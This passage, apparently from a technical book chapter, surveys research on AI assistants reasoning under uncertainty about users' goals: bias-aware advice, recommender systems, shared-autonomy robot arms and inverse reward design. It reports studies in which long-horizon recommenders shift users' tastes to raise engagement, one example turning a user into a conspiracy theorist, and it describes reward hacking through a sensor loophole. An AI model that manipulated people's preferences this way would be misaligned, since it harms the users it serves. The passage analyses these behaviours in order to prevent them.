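An assistant's beliefs can cover the user's biases as well as their goals. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that keeps probabilities for combinations of a goal and a bias. In one test, it advised simulated users choosing from 100 sights for a day trip. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

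If such a user turns down a museum 800 metres away, she may dislike museums or not want to change her route. An assistant that tracks both explanations can suggest a museum nearby to find out which is right. De Peuter and Kaski's planner assigns value to such suggestions because, like Fern and colleagues' search, it simulates the user's replies and what the assistant would learn from them.

Across 75 trials, users with this assistant had better trips after 18 or more interactions than users of systems that first inferred their preferences and then planned. Versions that assumed everyone had the bias, or that nobody did, performed significantly worse after 11 interactions. In a second test, simulated managers overestimated or underestimated demand for their stock. Advice raised their average total reward from 124 to 186, close to the 188 earned by an automated planner that knew their true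 goals.

The simulated users followed the same formulas that the assistant used to interpret them, and the assistant was designed to look for the kinds of bias they had. De Peuter and Kaski note that observing real people is not always enough to distinguish their biases from their goals. They also attribute much of the assistant's success to users' ability to reject bad advice. In a tempting feed, however, the bias makes people accept recommendations they would be better off rejecting.

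### A goal that recommendations can move

A designer can reduce one of these problems by accepting more of the other, through the choice of what θ stands for. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if θ is how someone feels from day to day, their behaviour is reasonable evidence of it, but it is wrong to assume that it stays fixed. If θ is what would be good for them overall, it may well stay fixed, but its connection to their behaviour could be extremely complicated.

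If a user's goal changed on its own, the program would only need to update its belief about that goal. But a recommender can cause the change and score higher as a result. If a wrong film scores 0, asking a question that reveals the film subscriber's goal raises the expected score from 0.6 to 1. Changing her taste so that she certainly wants A raises it by the same amount. If the program scores each film by what she likes at the time, its scoring does not favor asking over changing her taste.

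The planning horizon matters because influence usually takes time. Suppose changing her taste takes three evenings of films that score only 0.3, after which every film scores 1. If her taste stays the same, films score 0.6. Over five evenings, changing her taste scores a total of 2.9 and leaving it alone scores 3.0, but over six evenings the totals are 3.9 and 3.6. A program that plans only one evening ahead would never start to change her taste, because it would compare only 0.3 with 0.6.

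A planner that treats the news reader's goal as fixed but unknown can still change her taste by accident, though it cannot plan to do so because its model contains no such change. If months of gossip give her a real liking for it, the planner treats her later clicks as evidence that she wanted gossip all along. If the designer instead adds changing tastes to the model, the planner can predict how its recommendations will affect her taste and exploit those effects. A single policy trained to maximise long-run engagement can learn the same behaviour without representing tastes.

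### Measuring and penalising the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and an item is worth more to her the closer it lies to that direction. Her probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with its value to her. Her taste then shifts towards one that would let her enjoy more of what she expects to see, but it tends to stay close to her current taste. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes are around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

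The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over the long run. They then trained both again with a penalty for changing tastes. The penalised versions maximised the sum of three scores for the items users picked:

score = value under current taste + value under initial taste + value under "natural" taste

The "natural" taste is the one the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. The table shows average total scores when the researchers used the simulated users' true tastes for both training and evaluation.

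| Recommender | Current taste | Initial taste | Natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, and it drove users' tastes into one small region. Judged by users' initial tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-run recommender kept tastes much closer to where they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which a company might not accept. The penalised recommenders' high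 sum is unsurprising, since they were trained to maximise it.

A real service cannot observe tastes, so the researchers trained a network to infer a belief about them from 7,500 records of slates and choices. A penalised recommender trained only on this network's simulated users still scored 15.52 on the true sum. The network overestimated the unpenalised version's score, giving it 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it ranked the two correctly. An explicit belief about tastes lets designers estimate how a recommender would change people before they release it, which they cannot do with a record of engagement. But the researchers deliberately built a world in which manipulation is rewarded, so the experiment does not show how often real recommenders manipulate people.

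### Which version of the user should count

The penalty relies on a user's initial and natural tastes being safe guides. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question whether any such choice works in general. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy material. He rates it at −100 at first, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates more of it at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as they occur, converting him gives a higher total once the system plans at least three steps ahead.

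They prove a more general result for problems with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the change leads to a higher average reward than the system could ever get without it, then a long enough horizon makes the change optimal. They compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count:

| Ratings that count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the user holds at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
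| Those she holds at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the change |
| Those she holds at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Her current ones, with any influence forbidden | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Her current ones, one step ahead | Misses delayed harm |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a contested moral judgment |
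| All of them, with none worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

Even judging the system by a user's initial ratings can reward it for influencing her. A man who longs to be a poet would initially rate the system's encouragement highly, although he would hate the life once he had it. In Bob's case, the last rule permits only inaction, because his initial and later preferences conflict on every other option.

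The analysis assumes that the system knows every possible set of preferences and how each one changes, so better inference would not settle whose preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory that answers this question.

### Ways to limit the influence

Planning only one step ahead prevents a recommender from pursuing gradual changes in a user's taste, but it encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this problem. The best horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence a service is trying to avoid, and it may face several kinds at once.

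Penalties can target changes in taste directly, but they require a baseline. A random feed only roughly approximates having no recommender. A penalty based on it also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy opera.

Explicit controls let users help set the standard for recommendations. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that reorders posts from a person's engagement-ranked Twitter timeline according to her values. It works on top of an existing system, but it cannot bring back posts that the engagement ranking left out. Controls also record what the user wants now, so if Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist, he may use them to ask for more conspiracy theories.

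Planners can also model changing preferences explicitly. Meshram, Gopalan and Manjunath (2016), in *Optimal Recommendation to Users that React*, consider a listener who tires of a song as soon as she hears it. Her interest then recovers with probability q at each step. The service never sees her interest, only whether she likes the song when it plays. After k steps without the song, the probability that her interest is still low is (1 − q)^k, and the average reward for always waiting k steps is

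[λk + 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − q)^k] / (k + 1)

where λ is the reward for each step without the song, and ρ is the chance that she likes it even when her interest is low. With q = 0.3, ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the best wait is three steps, for an average reward of 0.398. Waiting only one step gives 0.335. If the service doesn't know q and ρ, it can learn them by Thompson sampling, drawing a pair of values before each wait.

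In this model, belief planning handles a changing taste well, and the listener benefits because the planner lets her interest recover. Meshram and colleagues point out that repetition may instead make someone want a song more. A planner that maximised her likes could then get more of them by playing the song until she wanted it, whether or not she would have chosen to acquire the taste.

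## A robot arm that helps before it knows the target

Someone steering a robot arm towards a cup usually has a simpler goal than the reader of a news feed. The arm's help does not change her goal, and each push of the joystick is evidence of which cup she wants. But the arm has to start moving before there is much evidence, and it can move in only one direction at a time.

In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot and the robot adds its own motion. Much of this research aims to help people with motor impairments pick things up or feed themselves. Steering without help is tedious because a joystick controls fewer kinds of movement at once than the arm can make. A user with a three-axis joystick and a six-jointed arm, for example, has to keep switching between modes that each control part of the movement.

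### Predicting one target first

The standard method finds the most probable target and then helps the user reach it. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, call this *predict-then-blend*. The arm follows a weighted average of two commands:

command = (1 − α) × user's input + α × robot's motion towards the predicted target

The weight α rises with the program's confidence in its prediction. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely targets. Their arm gives no help until the gap exceeds 30 percentage points, and α reaches its maximum of 0.7 when the gap exceeds 90 points. With two cups on the table, the arm therefore starts helping when the probability of one cup exceeds 65%, and helps the most when it exceeds 95%.

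A simpler rule sets confidence at max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cut-off distance. Beyond D, confidence is zero and the arm gives no help, even if the user is clearly heading for one object.

### Helping towards every target

Javdani and colleagues treat the problem as a POMDP in which the target is hidden. Their method alternates between updating the belief about the target and choosing a motion, without having to settle on one target.

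The user model assumes that people steer fairly efficiently, so an input is more probable under the targets it brings closer. After a series of inputs, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | inputs) ∝ P(g) · Π_t P(u_t | x_t, g)

where g is a target, u_t the input at time t and x_t the arm's position.

This product includes only the user's inputs. Some earlier methods inferred the target from the hand's starting and current positions, but once the robot is helping, the current position also reflects the robot's own movement. With two cups on the table, the arm would move towards the left one because it seemed more probable, and that movement would then count as further evidence for the left cup.

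The program chooses a motion using Fern and colleagues' shortcut score, with costs in place of values. For each target, it calculates the *cost-to-go*, which is the cost of the motion plus the lowest possible cost of completing the task afterwards. It then averages these costs, weighted by the belief, and the arm follows the motion that lowers this expected cost. The cost includes a penalty for departing from the user's command. Roboticists call this method *hindsight optimization*, or QMDP. Like the earlier score, it assumes the robot will know the target after the next step.

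That assumption makes planning fast, because once the target is known, the robot only has to plan a movement to it. The program solves this problem once for each target and averages the results. An exact plan would have to allow for every input the user might give at every later step. Javdani and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that the user would give no more input and the robot would finish the task alone, which let them calculate the remaining cost with a simple formula. An object that the hand can grasp in several ways, such as the ball with 16 grasps in one of their illustrations, adds little difficulty. Its remaining cost is the lowest among its grasps.

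Like Fern and colleagues' score, the method gives an action no credit for the information it would reveal, so the robot never drifts left merely to see whether the user pushes back. Javdani and colleagues see this as an advantage for shared autonomy. The user's constant steering provides evidence without any tests, and working against her to get more would probably frustrate her. But the method depends on her continuing to steer. If she lets go of the joystick, the arm moves towards the position with the lowest expected cost while its belief about her target stays the same.

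### Two cups on a grid

Suppose the hand moves one square at a time. One cup is three squares ahead and two to the left, and the other is three ahead and two to the right, so both are five steps away. The table shows how many steps remain after each possible move, and the average for two beliefs about how likely the left cup is to be the target.

| Hand's position | Move | Steps to left cup | Steps to right cup | Average if P(left) = 0.5 | Average if P(left) = 0.8 |
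|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Start | Left | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Start | Right | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Level with the cups | Forward | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Level with the cups | Left | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Level with the cups | Right | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the left cup, moving left from the start leaves an average of 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p steps. Moving forward leaves 4 steps, which is better unless p is 1, when the two moves tie. The same holds for moving right, so for the first three moves, no move is better than forward, whatever the probabilities. An arm that uses Jain and Argall's threshold would give no help during those moves if it still assigned the cups equal probability.

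When the hand is level with the cups, they are two steps away in opposite directions, and no move brings the hand closer to both. If the two cups are equally likely to be the target, moving left or right leaves an average distance of two steps, the same as staying put, so the arm gains nothing by moving until the user pushes one way. If the left cup has a probability of 0.8, moving left reduces the average to 1.4 steps.

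A real arm moves continuously, so the pulls towards the two cups can partly cancel. If each pull is as strong as the probability that its cup is the target, p for the left and 1 − p for the right, the net pull to the left is 2p − 1. From this point on, hindsight optimization behaves much like blending, and its help grows as one cup becomes more likely to be the target. Its advantage over blending comes from the part of the route that the targets share, so that advantage would largely disappear if the cups stood on opposite sides of the hand from the start.

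### Faster, but less popular

Javdani and colleagues tested the method on ten people, nine men and one woman. All had experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table in front of a robot arm. Participants moved the hand horizontally with one joystick and vertically with another, and pressed a button to close it. Each person picked up every object once with hindsight optimization and once with predict-then-blend. Half of them used predict-then-blend first. Two grasps failed with each system, and the participants repeated them.

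People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). Both systems used the same method to infer the target, so better prediction doesn't explain the difference. But the blending system set its level of help by the simple distance rule and gave no help at the starting position. In Jain and Argall's later comparison, a method based on that rule started helping significantly later than three alternatives. A blending system with a better measure of confidence might have reduced the difference.

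The ratings, however, favored blending. Asked whether they would like to use each method, participants gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1. When they compared the two directly on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people, but both ran against the researchers' prediction. Participants recognised that hindsight optimization was quick but felt more in control with blending. One who had become faster with hindsight optimization wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own".

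The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some users who preferred hindsight optimization left most of the movement to the assistance and used the joystick only to guide the arm to the right object. One never steered along one of the three axes because the arm was already moving along it towards all the objects. Users who preferred blending often steered against the assistance. Javdani and colleagues plot one such user, who still finished faster with the assistance they were resisting. Another participant disliked the system at first but came to prefer it slightly with practice.

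Users who fight the arm or leave the work to it also break the method's assumption that people steer as if they had no help. If someone relaxes her grip because the arm is doing well, or pushes hard to cancel an unwanted movement, her input no longer fits the user model. Javdani and colleagues hoped to extend the model to a game between the user and the robot, similar to the assistance games described earlier.

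*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) added two larger studies to the first. For one, the researchers recruited 23 people to use a robot arm for feeding, and hindsight optimization again made the task more efficient. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) cites this work as evidence that users prefer blending in simple tasks, where they have less to gain by giving up control.

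Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues first reported the other study, which involved no joystick, in a 2016 conference paper, *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*. Each of 28 participants wrapped gifts beside a robot that had its own work to do in the same space, so the robot needed to stay out of the person's way without knowing what she would do next. The robot collided with people less often and left them idle for less time when it planned for the whole distribution of possible goals than when it predicted one goal and then acted.

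All three studies compare planning for several goals with planning for one. None includes a policy trained on whole histories of joystick input, so they cannot show whether such a policy would also learn to move forward first.

### When the arm helps with the wrong thing

Hindsight optimization needs a list of targets and a cost function for each. With three objects on a table, a camera and some software can supply the list. In a kitchen, the user may want to open a drawer or wipe a plate, and a program that has only the positions of objects will treat her movements as an attempt to reach one of them.

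Jain and Argall warn that help towards the wrong target can be worse than no help, because the user has to undo it and the arm may hit something. Their study did not measure this harm directly, but it tested a common cause of wrong help, a user who changes her mind. A program that treats the target as fixed gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence. Their filter instead includes a 10% chance at each update that she has switched targets.

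Suppose the program assigns a 99% probability to the left cup being the target, and the user then decides on the right cup. Each new push is three times as probable if the target is the right cup than if it is the left. A program that assumes a fixed target needs five pushes before the right cup becomes more probable. With the 10% allowance, the probability of the left cup drops from 99% to 89% before the program counts the first push, and to about 42% after the second.

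Twelve able-bodied novices steered a robot arm through four tasks, sometimes changing their target partway through. After such changes, an existing method that assumed a fixed target often gave a high probability to the wrong one. The better of Jain and Argall's two filters, which used both the joystick input and the distance to each target, gave significantly more accurate probabilities in these trials. However, the fixed-target method generally started helping sooner, so allowing for a change of target can delay help for a user who keeps to her first choice. With help based on either filter, participants finished faster and switched joystick modes less often than without help.

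Small studies like these cover few arrangements of objects. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a search algorithm to look for failures of a published implementation of hindsight optimization in simulation. A simulated user steered the arm towards one of two or three bottles, with errors added to her path. The algorithm sorted scenarios into cells, for example by the distance between the bottles and the size of the errors. In each cell, it kept the scenario in which the arm took longest, up to a limit of ten seconds. It then made small changes to these scenarios and tested the results. After 10,000 scenarios in one version of the test, it had filled 63% of the cells, while random sampling had filled 22%.

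The arm predictably went to the wrong bottle when the bottles were close together and the user steered poorly. But it also failed when the user steered almost perfectly and wanted a bottle that stood close behind the other. It stopped at the front bottle, although she was still steering towards the back one.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The cost function assigned a constant cost to each step far from a target and a smaller cost to steps close to it, so when the hand passed the front bottle, the robot's belief concentrated on that bottle. The simulated user also pushed more gently as the hand approached each point on her planned path, and the robot's pull towards the front bottle cancelled her input. Pushing the joystick with full force freed the arm, so a real user could have overcome the robot's pull and reached her bottle.

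Both bottles were on the list of targets and the user made almost no mistakes, so the problem came from the assumed costs. Removing the lower cost near targets fixed it in the examples they tried. They also suggest penalising actions that make the robot very confident in one target, or allowing for the user to change their mind, as Jain and Argall do.

Predict-then-blend failed more dangerously in the same kind of search. When the user steered around one side of an obstacle and the robot planned to go around the other, averaging the two safe movements sent the arm into the obstacle. Hindsight optimization avoided these collisions. The researchers reproduced some of the scenarios from their searches on a real arm with a joystick, so the failures were not confined to the simulator.

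### Open-ended goals and visible beliefs

Recent work has tried to remove the fixed list of targets. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) describes an arm that uses a language model to propose goals during the task. The model receives a description of the scene and a record of the goals the user has completed or rejected. After the user opens the oven, for example, the model may add "put food in the oven" to the list. Between these updates, the program adjusts the probability of each goal by comparing the joystick input with the movement the goal would require. If the input fits none of the goals, the user gets full control.

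The language model also writes the code for each movement, and the program revises that code using the user's corrections. Twelve people who tried the system on various tabletop tasks spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with existing shared-autonomy methods. Fu and colleagues found that users had to stay involved because the generated movements contained mistakes.

This system estimates the probability of many goals but blends in help for only the most probable one, so it doesn't provide the early help that hindsight optimization gives when several goals share a first movement. That help is easy to calculate when the goals are positions on a table, because the program can average distances. It would be harder for goals such as "clean the plate" and "put food in the oven", which need different sequences of movements and have no common measure like distance unless somebody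 supplies one.

Other researchers have worked on the feeling that the arm has a mind of its own. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, point out that a user can't see what the robot has inferred. If it is helping her towards a tissue and a cup stands in the same direction, she has to keep steering in case it has chosen the cup. Their robot therefore prefers movements that reveal its inference. It scores the clarity of a movement a as

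L(a) = log P(a | most probable target) − log P(a | most confusable other target)

where P is the probability that a user with that target would move this way. The robot adds a multiple of this score to a measure of how close the movement brings the hand to the most probable target.

In the example with two cups, this changes the robot's first move from forward to left if the left cup is more probable. Moving forward scores zero for clarity because it suits both cups equally well, while moving left has a positive score. Both moves leave the left cup four steps away, so even a small weight on clarity makes the robot go left. The user then knows at once what the robot has inferred and can correct it. But if she wanted the right cup, it is now six steps away instead of four. Hindsight optimization moves the robot forward, which keeps both cups four steps away but gives her the least information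 about what the robot has inferred.

Liu and colleagues limit this risk by leaving more control with the user until the most likely target's probability passes 60% and the hand is fairly close to it. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. They tested the method with 20 people in a two-dimensional simulation and 15 people using a six-jointed arm. Users understood the robot's inferences significantly better and steered less than with standard shared autonomy. A robot could also signal its inference directly through visuals or sound. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 25 people that varied only these signals and kept the controller the same. Liu and colleagues object that such signals divide the user's attention between the display and the arm.

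Many of these experiments lasted for a single session, which leaves little time to get used to an arm that moves by itself. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports on longer use at home, with a mobile robot that responds to electrical signals from the user's muscles. Its assistance, a form of shared autonomy, aligned the robot with objects and helped it move between rooms. Practice also made unaided control much more efficient, but by the last day shared autonomy was faster and was rated more usable, with a similar workload. It saved the most time on tasks that involved crossing several rooms or lining up with distant objects. At close range, with a clear view, manual control was sometimes just as fast because users could see and correct the alignment themselves.

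## A robot that meets terrain its designer never mentioned

Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick can correct it as soon as it heads for the wrong cup. A robot that travels alone has only the reward function its designer wrote beforehand, with certain places in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider what the robot should do in a place the designer did not anticipate.

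In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She imagines a park with dirt, grass and gold, and writes a reward that makes the robot behave well there. The robot then works somewhere with lava. Alice never chose a value for lava, so the program's value for it is accidental, and a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through it.

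### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the reward Alice really wants, which is the goal θ in this problem. In place of a user model, the robot needs a model of the designer:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is the true value of the robot's behaviour in the design environment when it follows the written reward, and β measures how well designers write rewards. Alice is therefore likely to write any reward that produces good behaviour in the park, whatever it would produce elsewhere.

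Suppose the park has two routes to the gold, one over six squares of dirt and the other over three squares of grass. Each dirt square carries a penalty of 1. Each grass square carries a penalty of either 1 or 4, and the robot considers the two equally likely. With Alice's reward, the robot takes the dirt route, for a total penalty of 6. The grass route would have a total penalty of 3 or 12. If β is 0.5 and Alice could choose only between these two behaviours, she would pick the dirt route with probability 0.18 if the grass penalty is 1 and 0.95 if it is 4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the grass penalty is 4 rises from 50% to 84%.

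The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation, because the park has none. Both routes are worth the same whether lava is good or bad, so the robot's belief about lava stays at the prior. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described a company that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and has engineers adjust a tidying robot's reward until it works in all of them. By this reasoning, the tidying robot should trust its reward only for the kinds of things that were in the warehouse.

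Normalising these probabilities is difficult because the program must work out how the robot would have behaved under every other reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The other applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated the park behaviour β times, with a higher β when she is assumed to be more skilled. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments, and combines these rewards as separate observations. A reward written for a volcanic island would reduce the uncertainty about lava.

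### Why averaging can lead through the lava

Suppose the gold at the new site is worth 20. The direct route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. The robot has sampled three equally likely reward functions from its belief, and they differ only in the value of the lava square.

| Value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −4 | 12 |
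| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +20 | 36 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst | −4 | 12 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava because, as the average-reward result implies, it acts as if lava were certainly worth its mean value of zero. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that, as far as this robot can tell, the strange terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. A robot that plans for the worst sampled reward takes the detour, since its worst case is 12 on that route and −4 if it crosses.

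Filan asked why anyone should abandon expected utility. Hadfield-Menell attributed much of the problem to the prior. A symmetric prior is convenient, but unfamiliar terrain can be catastrophic, and no pleasant surprise would be large enough to offset that. If the lowest of the three values were −40 instead of −20, the direct route would average 9.3, and a robot that maximised expected reward would also take the detour. Planning for bad cases has a similar effect without requiring the designer to specify how bad they could be.

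This approach requires choosing how many rewards to sample. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the worst of a set of samples falls near a low percentile of the distribution, and that the size of the set determines which one. If one plausible reward in a hundred makes the terrain a disaster, ten samples include one about 10% of the time, and 300 samples about 95% of the time. A robot that plans for the worst sample is therefore more cautious when it samples more rewards.

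### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at this kind of planning "totally failed" and he took a long time to find out why. It failed because behaviour reveals a reward only up to an added constant. If Alice's true reward gave every route an extra 100 points, she would want the same behaviour, so the inference cannot determine the constant. The sampling procedure gives each sampled reward an arbitrary constant.

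The constants don't affect a robot that maximises the average score, since each one raises or lowers the scores of all routes equally. But they can ruin worst-case planning. Suppose the sampled reward that scores lava highly has a constant of −100. Under that reward, the direct route now scores −64 and the detour −88. Each is that route's lowest score under any of the sampled rewards, so a robot that picks the route with the best worst-case score drives into the lava.

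The remedy is to choose a reference behaviour that must get the same score under all the sampled rewards, and measure everything else relative to it. This choice determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. Suppose the robot is also unsure whether the gold is worth 20 or only 5. It can stay where it is or fetch the gold over eight squares of dirt.

- If the reference point is staying put, fetching the gold scores 12 or −3. The worst case is −3, so the robot stays.
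- If the reference point is the robot's behaviour in the park, where it reached the gold over six squares of dirt, fetching scores −2 for either value of the gold. Staying scores −14 or +1, with a worst case of −14, so the robot goes.

The belief is the same in both cases. Hadfield-Menell concluded that if a robot is to behave differently when it doesn't know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case". The designer has to specify this fallback because Bayesian inference cannot supply it.

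Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared these two reference points with a third, which scores a route against all the other routes available. Using behaviour in the design environment as the reference point worked best. They think this is because their design and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route much like one it had taken before. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. For example, a robot carrying something fragile might do better to stop.

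They also had to decide whether to look for the worst reward once per route or separately at every step. For example, a route might cross lava and a swamp, with two sampled rewards. One values lava at −20 and the swamp at +20, and the other does the reverse. Over the whole route, the values add up to zero under both rewards, so the route seems harmless. If the worst reward is chosen at each step, both terrains count as −20, for a total of −40. No single reward in the sample gives a total that low, but the step-by-step version was substantially more robust in their tests. They suggest that a small sample is likely to include a low value for each terrain, but unlikely to include one reward that gives every terrain a low value.

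### The tests in Lavaland

All the experiments in *Inverse Reward Design* are simulations on a grid called Lavaland. A program, not a person, generated the designer's rewards. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, lava covered 5% of the squares. The researchers compared how often the robot entered a lava square with how often a robot that took the designer's reward literally did.

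In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no evidence that its reward assigned lava the right value. A second version imitated *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well through a loophole. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in the design environment, but in the test environment one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The design environment gave no grounds for favouring either sensor, so the cautious robot went to targets on which both agreed.

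In two harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Many ways of weighting these numbers give similar values for dirt, grass and targets but very different ones for lava. The sampled rewards therefore varied widely on lava squares, and the cautious robot avoided them without having to recognise lava. When the written reward used the 50 numbers directly, the results were similar to those of the simple versions. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, both robots did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The cautious robot was still looking for rewards that were weighted sums of the 50 numbers, but the behaviour it had to explain now depended on the classifier's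 labels, which are not such a sum. This made it harder to find a reward that fitted the behaviour, and the robot also had to work out how uncertain that reward was.

The cautious robot substantially outperformed the literal one overall, but the measure favours caution, since a robot that never left its starting square would have had a perfect score. The experiments show that the inference correctly identifies what the robot should be uncertain about, but they do not show how much useful work a robot gives up by avoiding those things.

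The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of features and warn that these would fail if the features were the amounts of red, green and blue in each square. For example, a weighted sum that penalised red because of lava and green because of grass would penalise yellow gold most of all, since yellow combines red and green.

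### How cautious a robot should be

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unexpected giant pot of gold. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) extend this objection in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. A self-driving car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner need not avoid a patch of red floor in case it is lava. A car can also be too cautious, for example by never merging onto a busy motorway.

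Their method, BROIL, lets the designer choose a point between the average and the worst cases:

score = λ · (average value) + (1 − λ) · (average value in the worst cases)

The second average, called *conditional value at risk*, covers a fixed share of the sampled rewards, such as the worst 5%. Suppose the robot samples 100 rewards. Crossing a strange patch is worth 16 under 99 of them and −84 under the last, while the detour is again worth 12. The average for crossing is 15, and the average of the worst five is −4. Crossing therefore scores 15λ − 4(1 − λ), which exceeds 12 when λ is above about 0.84. With the same 100 samples, a vacuum cleaner with λ at 0.9 crosses the patch and a car with λ at 0.5 takes the detour.

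Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small simulated problems. In one, a factory must decide when to replace an ageing machine's parts. Not replacing them usually costs little but occasionally costs a lot. With λ at 1, the program never replaced anything. At lower values, it sometimes replaced parts, which greatly reduced the worst losses and raised the average cost only slightly.

The reference point also matters in the other problem. The program was given one demonstration, which reached an exit using only white squares, and had to plan from a corner where the shortest way out crossed red ones. With λ at 0, the most cautious setting, it took a shortcut through a red square. Some of the sampled rewards penalized white squares heavily and red ones only slightly more, so a short route limited the total penalty. When the program instead scored each plan relative to the demonstrator's, the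 same setting avoided red squares.

BROIL uses linear programming to find its policy, and it has solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. That version needs a finite list of states and a known model of the world. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts its objective to continuous movement and unknown dynamics. In both versions, someone has to choose λ, and Brown and colleagues warn that the method does not guarantee safety.

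A robot can be cautious in this way without keeping track of its uncertainty as it travels. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) compute a distribution over the value of each terrain, then reduce it to a single reward before the robot sets out. If a terrain's value is too uncertain, the program gives it the lowest value on the list. Otherwise it uses the mean. In the lava example, lava would get −20, and any ordinary route planner would take the detour. Ellis and colleagues prefer this method because it saves computation in the field and lets engineers trace the robot's decisions to one fixed reward. But that reward does not distinguish terrain known to be bad from terrain nobody has evaluated, so the robot has no reason to ask about the unevaluated terrain.

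They tested the method on a simulated ground robot in a three-dimensional village. The robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios and spent less time on it in all three than it did with related methods. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, remark that researchers rarely test learned cost maps for off-road driving on physical hardware. With their own method, changing the vehicle's tolerance for risk changed how it drove, especially on slopes and in tall grass.

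### Heading for the uncertainty

A robot that is still learning may have the opposite reason to care about uncertainty. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, published in June, describe a planner that is drawn to actions whose reward is uncertain. The system learns its reward from comparisons, in which a judge sees two stretches of movement and picks the better one. It trains several copies of its models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It then chooses movements by

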